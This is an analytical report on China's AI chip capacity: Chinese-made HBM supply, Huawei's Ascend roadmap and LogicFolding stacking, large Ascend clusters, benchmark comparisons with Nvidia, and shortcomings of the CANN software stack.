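CXMT has commercial reasons to keep making ordinary DRAM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM because its price had risen so much. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped only 11% more memory than in the previous quarter, but its average price rose by 57% and its operating margin reached about 70%.

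Low yields make HBM even less attractive. A wafer with a 21% yield gives about a quarter as much working memory as one with an 80% yield, assuming both hold the same amount. HBM would have to sell for nearly four times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue, before the extra cost of stacking. At a 40% yield, it would have to sell for twice as much. But Digital Today cites a TrendForce forecast that the gap between HBM3E and DDR5 prices would narrow sharply during 2026.

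However, Chinese chip designers may accept expensive Chinese stacks, because they are desperate for HBM and Reuters' sources say it costs several times the normal price through unofficial channels. The state also has influence over CXMT. Investment vehicles backed by the city of Hefei own more than 30% of the company and kept funding it through almost a decade of losses. Wang and colleagues expect the government to press CXMT to make more HBM than it would for commercial reasons alone, and their forecast includes this pressure.

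#### XMC and other suppliers

XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker linked to the flash-memory company YMTC, is China's main second source of HBM. XMC's output and yields are not public, so Epoch AI assumes that it will make a tenth as much as CXMT and sell all of it to Huawei. XMC would then provide about 12% of Huawei's Chinese-made HBM in 2026. A second supplier with its own production line would give Huawei some protection if CXMT had problems or favoured other customers. Epoch AI also expects JHICC and Swaysure, two smaller memory makers, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

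### Using slower memory to read prompts

Huawei's main workaround is the Ascend 950PR, a chip that uses memory similar to LPDDR, the type common in phones. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities, and the 950PR's memory doesn't need tall stacks of chips. But its bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for Huawei's 950DT.

This hurts decode much more than prefill. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a piece of text, often part of a word) and stores each parameter in 4 bits. The parameters take up 50 gigabytes. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 2,000 trillion operations, which would take either Ascend one second at its peak 4-bit speed. In prefill the chip can apply each parameter to many tokens at once, so it rereads the 50 gigabytes far less often than in decode.

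| Task for one user | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 10,000-token prompt | 1 second | 1 second |
| Read the parameters once | 31 milliseconds | 12.5 milliseconds |
| Maximum speed of the answer | 32 tokens a second | 80 tokens a second |

Real systems are slower than this, and they serve many users at once, so each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. But the chip must also read stored data from each user's conversation, so bandwidth still matters. A data centre can use both chips and pass the results from 950PRs to 950DTs, which reserves the scarce HBM for decode.

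The approach makes sense even without a shortage. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has the same 4-bit speed and bandwidth as the 950PR, and thinks American laboratories may also be using the Nvidia chip for prefill. The approach helps less when a model writes long answers or long chains of reasoning, because decode is then a larger share of the work.

Huawei's published roadmap through 2029 does not include another chip of this kind, though severe shortages could lead the company to add one. New model designs that need less bandwidth would make slower memory more useful. These designs would also help Nvidia, which is considering putting less memory in its future chips.

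### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's projections start from the wafer forecasts of Wang and colleagues. The last column shows the share of CXMT's HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to receive as other Chinese designers grow.

| End of year | CXMT's total wafers a month | Wafers for HBM | Share for HBM | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | |
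| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 75% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 70% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

New memory capacity takes time to produce chips. With Epoch AI's five-month lag between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend, the Ascends that Huawei finishes in 2028 use wafers started between August 2027 and July 2028. If CXMT expands steadily, it will average about 60,000 HBM wafers a month over that period. Much of the benefit of reaching 100,000 a month would come in 2029.

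Epoch AI expects Huawei to make almost 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese-made HBM, about eight times as many as in 2026. That would be about 1% of Nvidia's output of nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as many as Huawei. Measured by total memory bandwidth, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

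Large-scale smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At that price, $40 billion would buy about 2.7 billion gigabytes, nearly 13 times China's entire 2024 stockpile of foreign HBM. SMIC would also need to make enough logic dies to use the memory.

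For 2030, Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. This would be 18 times their HBM capacity in late 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The calculation depends on rough guesses about the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications.

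Logic chip production could become the limit in this case. At the yields and performance assumed for the Ascend 950, making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take 100,000 to 150,000 advanced logic wafers a month. China hopes to produce 100,000 a month within a few years, but some of those wafers would go to chips other than Ascends. Better chip designs would reduce the number of wafers needed.

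### Why chip performance matters more by 2028

Huawei's disadvantage on Chinese HBM is the product of how much usable memory each company has and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

gap in output = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
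| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Between 2026 and 2028, Huawei's gap with Nvidia in usable memory shrinks by a factor of almost seven as CXMT expands and its yields improve. But Nvidia also moves to much faster chips, which more than triples its advantage in computing power per gigabyte, so the gap in total computing power only halves. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, Nvidia would have 2.7 times as much computing power in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. More memory would still help Huawei greatly in 2028, but it could no longer close most of the gap.

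Nvidia's ninefold advantage in computing power per gigabyte depends partly on how much memory it puts in Rubin Ultra, its main chip for 2028. Epoch AI's median assumption is 256 gigabytes, but early reports gave 1 terabyte and more recent ones go as low as 192 gigabytes. With 1 terabyte per chip, Nvidia could make a quarter as many chips from the same memory. Its advantage would fall to a little more than twofold, and Huawei's output would be closer to 4% of Nvidia's than 1%. With 192 gigabytes, the advantage would rise to about twelvefold.

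Huawei could also use less memory for each unit of computing power. That would let it make more chips from the same amount of HBM, but SMIC would have to produce more logic for each gigabyte.

### Which assumptions recent news has changed

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 now looks too high. It includes 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM from CXMT and XMC, but CXMT apparently began mass production of suitable memory only in November. That would leave Huawei only a few weeks to package the 960,000 stacks those chips need. Huawei's unnamed supplier may have provided some memory earlier. If it did not, and Huawei made none of these chips, the estimate of Huawei's total output would fall from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's output.

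China may make less HBM than previously expected, even though the outlook for yields has improved. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese HBM3E to be enough for about 800,000 AI chips in 2027, less than a fifth of the total it expects China to ship. Suppose a wafer holds 500 HBM dies and each AI chip uses four stacks of eight dies. At a 40% yield, 800,000 chips would require about 11,000 wafers a month. Even at a 20% yield, they would require only about 21,000, well below the 30,000 a month that Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to reach by the end of 2026. Larger stacks could explain some of the gap. Otherwise, Morgan Stanley must expect CXMT to assign fewer wafers to HBM or to have trouble stacking all the dies.

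Delays in stacking are plausible. CXMT's new 17.1 billion yuan HBM stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year. Ordinary DRAM also remains scarce. Morgan Stanley estimates a shortfall of 17% in 2026 and 15% in 2027, so CXMT still has a strong commercial reason to use its wafers for ordinary DRAM instead of HBM.

These changes hardly affect the comparison with Nvidia. If Huawei received 70% of the supply that Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2027 and used it in chips like the Ascend 950, it would make 560,000 chips, equal to about 280,000 H100s. That is 1.2% of what Nvidia makes in 2026, and Nvidia will make more in 2027.

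The new capacity figures suggest slower growth through 2030. Epoch AI suggested that CXMT could increase its HBM capacity tenfold from the end of 2026, partly because analysts expected its total DRAM capacity to triple. Nomura now gives a target of about 600,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030, up from 350,000 at the end of 2026. If CXMT used 30% of those wafers for HBM, it would have 180,000 a month, a sixfold increase. The optimistic case of 2 million DRAM wafers a month would then require other Chinese companies to process more than twice as many as CXMT.

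## Can packaging and stacked chips make up for older transistors?

Packaging and stacking can make each Chinese AI chip much faster without better transistors, but mostly by putting more silicon into it. Huawei plans to put more dies side by side in each Ascend chip until about 2030, then start stacking its logic dies as well. Nvidia is pursuing both methods too, and its transistors are about twice as dense as Huawei's.

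### More dies in one package

In side-by-side packaging, a factory makes several dies of moderate size, tests them and places the good ones on an interposer with memory around them. The main benefit is higher yield. At the 0.26 defects per square centimetre assumed earlier for SMIC, a wafer provides about eight working dies of 800 square millimetres, or 50 of 400 square millimetres. The 50 smaller dies make 25 pairs, each with as much logic as one large die, so the wafer provides about three times as much working logic, before any packaging losses.

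Adding still more dies to each package does not repeat this gain. The 50 dies could make 25 chips with two dies each or 12 chips with four, and the total computing power would be about the same. Larger packages can still help because data moves faster within a package than between packages, so the logic is idle less of the time.

### Huawei's roadmap after the September 2026 update

In September 2025, Huawei scheduled the Ascend 960 for the last quarter of 2027 and the 970 for the last quarter of 2028 (Fortune, 2025). A year after that announcement, it split the 960 into two chips and moved both to earlier dates. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The specifications of the future chips come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

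| Chip | Planned date | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 or 96 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 14,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
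| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 28,000 | 384 | 38.4 |

Denser transistors account for little of this growth. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, and the 970 to use N+4, which adds about 20%. The 970's 8-bit speed is 3.6 times that of the 950, so

3.6 = 1.2 from density × 3 from everything else

"Everything else" includes chip design and clock speed, but Epoch AI thinks most of it has to come from larger dies or more of them. If all of it came from extra die area, the 970 would need about 2,400 square millimetres of logic. That equals six dies of the size used in the 950, which has two.

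A package that size would be harder to make, but not impossible. The Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910C packages work. A factory would get that yield if it attached each of the ten parts successfully 97.8% of the time. At the same success rate, a package with six logic dies and eight stacks would have a packaging yield of 73%. Each failure would also waste six logic dies instead of two.

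The 4-bit speed grows sevenfold from the 950 to the 970, partly because Huawei is raising the ratio of 4-bit to 8-bit speed. The 950 does twice as many 4-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones, while the 960PR and 970 do about four times as many. The added 4-bit speed helps with inference on models that tolerate 4-bit numbers, but much less with work that needs greater precision.

#### Where the update overtakes older estimates

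Before the September announcement, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in 4-bit speed per chip to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027, based on roughly 35,000 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's Rubin and 2,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950. Rubin's lead would be just under ninefold over the 960DT and about 4.4-fold over the 960PR. Epoch AI also saw no sign that Huawei would make another chip with slower memory after the 950PR, but the 960PR is probably one, since it has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth.

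Much less has changed at 8 bits. Both versions of the 960 will only match the H100's peak speed, about five years after Nvidia began shipping that chip.

The earlier dates may also add little to Huawei's total output, because each 960DT needs so much memory. The Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expected for 2026 would fill 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each, equal to 120,000 H100s. The same memory would fill only 80,000 Ascend 960DTs, equal to about 80,000 H100s. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, by the graphics-chip analyst Peddie (2026), notes that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up with demand.

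Complete systems will also arrive later than the first chips. Huawei will start selling its large Ascend 960 systems in the third quarter of 2027, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026).

#### TSMC's larger packages

TSMC measures its packages in multiples of the largest possible die, about 850 square millimetres. The area includes memory as well as logic.

| Year | Largest planned TSMC package | Approximate area (mm²) |
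|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5× | 4,700 |
| 2027 | 9.5× | 8,100 |
| 2028 | 14× | 11,900 |

An Ascend 970 with 2,400 square millimetres of logic and eight memory stacks of about 110 square millimetres each would need roughly 3,300 square millimetres, plus some space for communication circuits. Huawei's 2028 package could therefore be smaller than what TSMC offers in 2026. Nvidia's transistors are also denser, so Huawei is unlikely to close the gap through packaging alone.

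### How LogicFolding works

LogicFolding is Huawei's name for splitting one logic circuit across two or more stacked layers. This fits more transistors onto each square millimetre of the package and shortens the wires between them. For example, splitting a square circuit into two equal square layers makes each layer about 29% narrower than the original and shortens the wires that cross it by the same proportion.

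Shorter wires matter because a chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal path. The delay of a simple wire grows with the square of its length, since a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance. Making the wire 29% shorter roughly halves the delay. In practice, designers divide long wires with buffers, which limit the delay but use space and power. A folded circuit needs fewer buffers, and the time saved lets it run faster or at a lower voltage.

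The layers need an enormous number of connections. Solder bumps are too large, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly:

1. The factory polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat.
2. It lines up the copper pads on one surface with those on the other.
3. It presses the surfaces together, and the insulating material around the pads sticks.
4. It heats the stack, which makes the copper expand and fuse.

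The pads in Huawei's first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, are 1.5 micrometres apart, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). That spacing allows about 444,000 connections per square millimetre, compared with 625 for solder bumps 40 micrometres apart. The whole chip would therefore have about 54 million connections, which fits Huawei's figure of more than 50 million, reported in 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*. The same article says more than 5 million of the connections carry signals. Huawei plans to reduce the spacing to 1 micrometre in its next generation, which would more than double the number of connections.

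Stacking logic dies adds computing power but doesn't make it easier to supply them with data. Memory and network connections sit along a die's edges, so doubling its width and length quadruples its area but only doubles the space for connections. A second layer of logic adds no edge space. Huawei's longer-term answer is to bond memory directly above or below the logic, where connections can cover the whole face of the die.

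### What teardowns of the Kirin 9050 Pro found

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in September 2026. It says the chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, about 54% more than the Kirin 9030 Pro's 155 million. It also says the chip's fastest processor cores use 41% less power for the same performance, and that its peak clock speed is 13% higher.

Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro stacks two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, according to photographs by the chip analysis firm Kurnal Insights reported in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). The previous generation had a single die of about 122 square millimetres, so Huawei used nearly twice as much silicon to get about 50% more transistors. Huawei calculates transistor density using the area of the package that the stack covers, not the total area of both dies. Counting the area of both dies, the chip has about 119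 million transistors per square millimetre, 23% fewer than its predecessor.

Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports an analysis by the video channel Geekerwan, which found that SMIC probably made the chip's upper die on its N+3 process and the lower die on the older N+2. The lower die holds input and output circuits and the cache, a small, fast memory for data the processor needs often. About 80,000 vertical connections pass through it to bring power and signals from the package, and the space around them takes up 8% of its usable area.

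These findings leave some doubt about how much logic Huawei has stacked. Downing (2026) also raises this question in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. The major circuit blocks span both dies, so the design goes beyond adding a separate cache chip. But most arithmetic units are on the upper die, with their caches underneath. An AI chip with arithmetic units on both layers would be harder to cool and power.

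Huawei's power figures also reflect the 9050 Pro's new processor designs, so stacking the dies may by itself save much less than 41%. Yicai Global reports the 41% as an increase in energy efficiency, which would be a smaller gain, because using 41% less power for the same work means 69% more work per watt.

Even so, selling the chip in phones is progress beyond a laboratory demonstration. The research firm Bernstein, cited by IT之家, thinks the chip reduced Huawei's gap with Apple's phone chips from about four years to three. But Huawei has limited the Pro version to expensive phones, and one analyst quoted by IT之家 suspects that the yield of finished packages is still low.

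### Why large AI chips are harder to fold

The method of bonding has a large effect on yield. A factory can bond two whole wafers and then cut out the stacks, but good dies will often end up attached to bad ones. If the same defect density applies to both wafers,

share of stacks with two good dies = (yield of one die)²

Alternatively, the factory can cut up one or both wafers, test the dies and bond only good ones. This avoids wasting working dies on defective ones, but the factory must pick up and align each die separately. The table is based on 0.26 defects per square centimetre and no bonding failures.

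| Area of each die (mm²) | Yield of one die | Stacks with two good dies, without sorting | Working stacks from two wafers, without sorting | Working stacks from two wafers, using only good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (Kirin 9050 Pro) | 73% | 53% | 280 | 383 |
| 400 (Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% | 18 | 50 |
| 800 | 12% | 1.6% | 1 | 8 |

Bonding whole wafers is therefore practical for phone chips but extremely wasteful for large AI dies. Spare cores would reduce the waste. If they raised the usable share of 400-square-millimetre dies to 70%, about half of the unsorted stacks would work. Huawei could also fold smaller dies and place several stacks side by side.

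Heat is another obstacle. Folding the same circuit into half the area doubles the heat per square millimetre unless the circuit uses less power:

change in heat per area = 2 × (1 − power saving)

With a 41% saving, heat per square millimetre would still rise by 18%. Huawei reports a 66% saving for the phone's AI processor, which would lower the heat per square millimetre, but part of that saving comes from a new design. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds. In a stack, heat from the layer farther from the cooler also has to pass through the other layer.

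Power also has to pass through the stack. The upper die in the Kirin gets its power through the lower one, and an Ascend would need tens of times as much current. More or thicker vertical connections could carry it, but they would leave less room for circuits.

Alignment also gets harder with size. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius. If one wafer is one degree warmer than the other, pads near the edge of a 300 mm wafer shift by about 0.4 micrometres, more than a quarter of the distance between the Kirin's pads. Large dies can also bend slightly, which leaves gaps between pads. Each extra layer adds to these problems.

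### What "1.4 nm-equivalent" means

Huawei's target for 2031 is 400 million transistors per square millimetre, which it compares with a 1.4 nm process. The comparison is about density. The transistors themselves would still be 5 to 7 nm-class devices, with roughly the same switching speed and energy use as before. The power a chip uses for switching is approximately

power ∝ number of active transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

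A new process node usually lowers each transistor's capacitance and sometimes its voltage. Stacking mainly increases the number of transistors, although shorter wires reduce capacitance and may allow a lower voltage. Epoch AI therefore expects a folded chip to have worse power efficiency, yield and cost than a single-layer chip from a real 1.4 nm process. The folded chip could do more arithmetic than a flat chip of the same width, but only if the cooling system could remove the extra heat.

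Huawei also counts transistors more generously than SemiAnalysis does. For the 2025 phone chip, Huawei's figure was 155 million and SemiAnalysis's was 113 million. If that ratio still holds in 2031, Huawei's 400 million would be about 290 million by SemiAnalysis's count.

Until then, Huawei expects density to rise slowly, from 238 million in 2026 to 292 million in 2030. Two layers of its 2025 process could hold at most about 310 million, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei will spend these years folding more of each chip. Huawei could then make the jump to 400 million by adding a third layer, but it might not need one. SMIC's possible N+5 process would provide about 224 million per layer by Huawei's count, or nearly 450 million in two full layers.

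#### Huawei's dates beside Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects the first AI chip with LogicFolding to be the Ascend 990, in 2030. Huawei credits its "Tau" approach for the faster Ascend roadmap, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026). But Tau means reducing delays anywhere in a computing system, including its networks and software, so Huawei's claim does not imply that it will stack the logic in the 960.

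Nvidia will reportedly stack dies in its Feynman chips in 2028, two years before the first folded Ascend. If both layers use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, Epoch AI estimates a combined density of more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for the unfolded Ascend 970. That also exceeds Huawei's target for 2031, even though Huawei counts transistors more generously. Nvidia could use an older process for one of the layers, which would reduce its advantage. Nvidia also has to solve the same heat and yield problems, so Feynman could be late.

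### China's access to bonding tools

US export controls do much less to restrict hybrid bonding than advanced lithography. Epoch AI lists the status of the main tools:

| Task | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vertical connections | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
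| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | To a limited extent |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding individual dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Much of the polishing equipment is also uncontrolled. "No" in the table means that no rule restricts that type of tool for all of China. Huawei and SMIC may still need a licence for an American machine because they are on the Entity List. But some suppliers are not American, including EV Group, which is Austrian, and Besi, which is Dutch. China is also developing its own alternatives. Naura presented a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026, and Hwatsing makes polishing equipment.

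The controls matter more for chips with three or more layers, because the middle layers need vertical connections through the silicon. The controls do not completely block production of these connections, since the Kirin 9050 Pro already has about 80,000 of them.

Chinese companies also have packaging experience. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory. But flash memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects, so YMTC's experience will help more with alignment and bonding than with cooling an Ascend chip.

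Stacking also increases demand for wafers, which these packaging companies cannot supply. If Huawei folded an Ascend 950 without shrinking its footprint, each chip would need four logic dies instead of two, so each wafer would supply half as many chips. In *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the Chinese economist Liu Gang says that a new chip architecture is not enough "if manufacturing capacity cannot keep up".

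## Can large clusters and better software make weaker chips competitive?

Huawei can partly make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them and improving its software. In one published test, a carefully tuned Huawei system ran a DeepSeek model about 90% as fast per chip as Nvidia's H100. In another, software changes almost tripled the training speed of the same Ascend chips. But neither method lets Huawei make more chips, and Nvidia is improving its networks and software too.

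### From 72 chips to 8,192

Chips that work on the same model constantly exchange data, and they sit idle when it arrives late. Designers therefore use their fastest network to connect a limited group of chips, called a scale-up domain, and slower links to connect the domains. Nvidia's domain is a rack of 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. The table uses figures from Epoch AI.

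| System | Chips in one domain | Data each chip can send (terabytes a second) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | 2025 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | planned for late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | planned for 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | already shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | second half of 2026 |
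| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 | expected in 2028 |

Huawei's advantage is smaller than the chip counts suggest. Its SuperPoD has 114 times as many chips as a rack of Nvidia B300s, but only about 17 times the peak arithmetic speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is equivalent to roughly 310 H100s, while the B300 rack is equivalent to about 240.

Nvidia's rack has a non-blocking network, which means all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they send it to. CloudMatrix 384 also has a non-blocking network, but with less than half the speed per chip. Huawei cannot build one for 8,192 chips, so the SuperPoD's network has layers. Each rack has 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024 chips, and further switches connect eight groups.

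Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte a second is the rate at which each chip can put data into the network. Each chip shares a rack with only 63 of the other 8,191, and seven-eighths are in other groups. Data for those distant chips has to travel over shared links. If the links out of each group could carry a quarter of what its chips can send, and every chip sent data to another group at once, each would get 0.25 terabytes a second instead of 1. Huawei has not published measurements of how much data can reach distant chips at once.

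Communication between Nvidia's chips also slows when it leaves the rack, from 0.9 to 0.1 terabytes a second. But each chip is so fast that a job needs fewer of them, so more of the communication can stay inside one rack. Huawei's design is most useful for jobs that need a larger number of closely connected chips than an Nvidia rack holds, provided engineers can keep most of the traffic local. Google accepts a similar compromise in systems of up to 9,216 of its own AI chips, where communication speed also depends on where the chips are in the system.

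### The cost in electricity, optical parts and failures

Copper cables can carry very fast signals only over short distances, so Huawei connects racks with optical fibre. Each optical link needs a module at both ends to convert between electrical signals and light. With modules that carry 400 gigabits a second, CloudMatrix 384 would need about 3,100 links and more than 6,000 modules for every chip to send 0.4 terabytes a second to other racks. The network inside an Nvidia NVL72 rack uses copper, so it needs no optical modules. Each module adds to a system's cost and power use and is another part that can fail.

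Failures become frequent in very large systems. Suppose each chip, together with its share of the network, fails once every five years on average. A 72-chip Nvidia rack would then have a failure about every 25 days, CloudMatrix 384 about every five days and an 8,192-chip SuperPoD about every five hours. Seventeen of the Nvidia racks, which together have about the same arithmetic speed as the SuperPoD, would have one about every day and a half. After a failure, a training run may have to restart from its last saved state.

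Weaker chips also use more electricity for the same work. The B300 does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the Ascend 950. If it drew twice as much power, it would do about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per kilowatt-hour, and an Ascend owner would have to pay 70% less per kilowatt-hour to have the same electricity bill for the same work. Nvidia says its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, so the difference could grow.

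Cheap power makes this inefficiency easier to accept, but the chip costs more than the electricity. At an assumed price of $20,000, an Ascend costs about 46 cents an hour over five years. If it drew 1.5 kilowatts, including networking and cooling, its electricity would cost 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a country that wants to use weak chips in very large numbers, the total supply of power matters more than its price. Two million Ascend 950s, equal to a million H100s, would need 3 gigawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors produce. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can probably power such systems more easily than it can make the chips for them.

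### Spreading a mixture-of-experts model over many chips

Mixture-of-experts models suit large systems. Each layer of such a model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts in most layers, and it uses eight of those experts for each token.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to put one expert on each die, using up to 320 dies in 160 Ascend 910Cs. The benefit comes from reading the parameters less often. The next table compares this arrangement with an eight-chip system, assuming each chip is producing answers for 96 users.

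| | 8 chips | 160 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each step | 768 | 15,360 |
| Experts on each die | 16 | 1 |
| Average tokens for each expert | 24 | 480 |

In both systems, a die has to read an expert's parameters from memory before using them to process tokens. With 160 chips, each read serves 20 times as many tokens. Each die also has more memory left for users' conversations.

But the chips then have to send tokens to the right experts and collect the results in every layer. The messages are small, so low latency matters more than high bandwidth. On CloudMatrix, Zuo and colleagues measured 152 microseconds for sending tokens among 256 dies and 149 for collecting the results. DeepSeek reported 194 and 360 microseconds on 256 Nvidia H800s, one of Nvidia's versions for China with slower links, which sent their data over a network between servers. CloudMatrix would probably have a smaller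 advantage, if any, over chips in a 72-chip Nvidia rack.

Other ways to divide a model suit the SuperPoD less well. If engineers split a single matrix calculation across distant chips, the chips must repeatedly combine large partial results, often over shared links.

### How fast Ascend systems run existing models

Zuo and colleagues, who work for Huawei and the Chinese AI cloud company SiliconFlow, tested CloudMatrix 384 with DeepSeek-R1. Their Nvidia figures come from tests run by others. The H100 figures are published results for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, and the H800 figures come from DeepSeek.

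| Tokens a second per chip | Ascend 910C | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, normal operation | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| Reading prompts, ideal or optimised conditions | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
| Writing answers | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850 to 2,325 |

The 910C was about 10% slower than the H100 at both reading prompts and writing answers. Zuo and colleagues emphasise speed relative to peak arithmetic performance, and on that measure the 910C beat the H100 by 18% and 17% respectively. The measure favours the 910C for writing answers. Speed at that task depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is fairly similar on the two chips, so dividing by peak arithmetic speed makes the 910C look more efficient because its peak is lower.

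Still, 90% of the H100's speed is much better than the 60% that DeepSeek's researchers reportedly found for the same chip. Zuo and colleagues had tuned their system for one model and converted that model to 8-bit integers. The converted model's scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's own service. The result depends on how quickly users want answers. Output per chip fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens a second when each user had to receive a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50.

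DeepSeek has since reported results from a commercial service. On 1 December 2026 it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash, one of its smaller models, on Ascend chips. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each user received 138 tokens a second. These figures cover two hours of operation on the Ascend 950, according to *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026). The delay may be short partly because the system reused stored results from earlier prompts instead of calculating them again.

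DeepSeek also reported revenue of 118 yuan, or about $17.60, per Ascend per hour at its off-peak prices. In October it had given a figure of $38 per chip without naming the chip, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). If that was an Nvidia chip with similar traffic, revenue per Ascend was a little less than half as much.

### What CUDA does and where CANN falls short

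Developers usually write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the model into operations like matrix multiplication. On Nvidia hardware, CUDA provides fast kernels (small programs that run on the chip) for these operations, along with tools for writing new kernels, finding errors and moving data between chips. CANN does the same job for Ascend chips, but Huawei first released it in 2018, more than a decade after CUDA. Epoch AI thinks CANN is still years behind.

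The gap is largest when a new model needs an operation for which Huawei has no fast kernel. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute ran into this problem when training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. According to its report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), openly available training code used only 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed for calculations the model needed.

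Communication took 52% of the time the team measured on the chips. Of that, combining partial results and synchronising copies of the model took 48%, while traffic between experts took less than 15% because the network was fast. The kernels varied greatly in quality. Those for ordinary matrix multiplication kept the chip's matrix units more than 90% busy, but those for sparse attention, which selects the relevant parts of a long text, left the arithmetic units mostly idle while data moved between memories.

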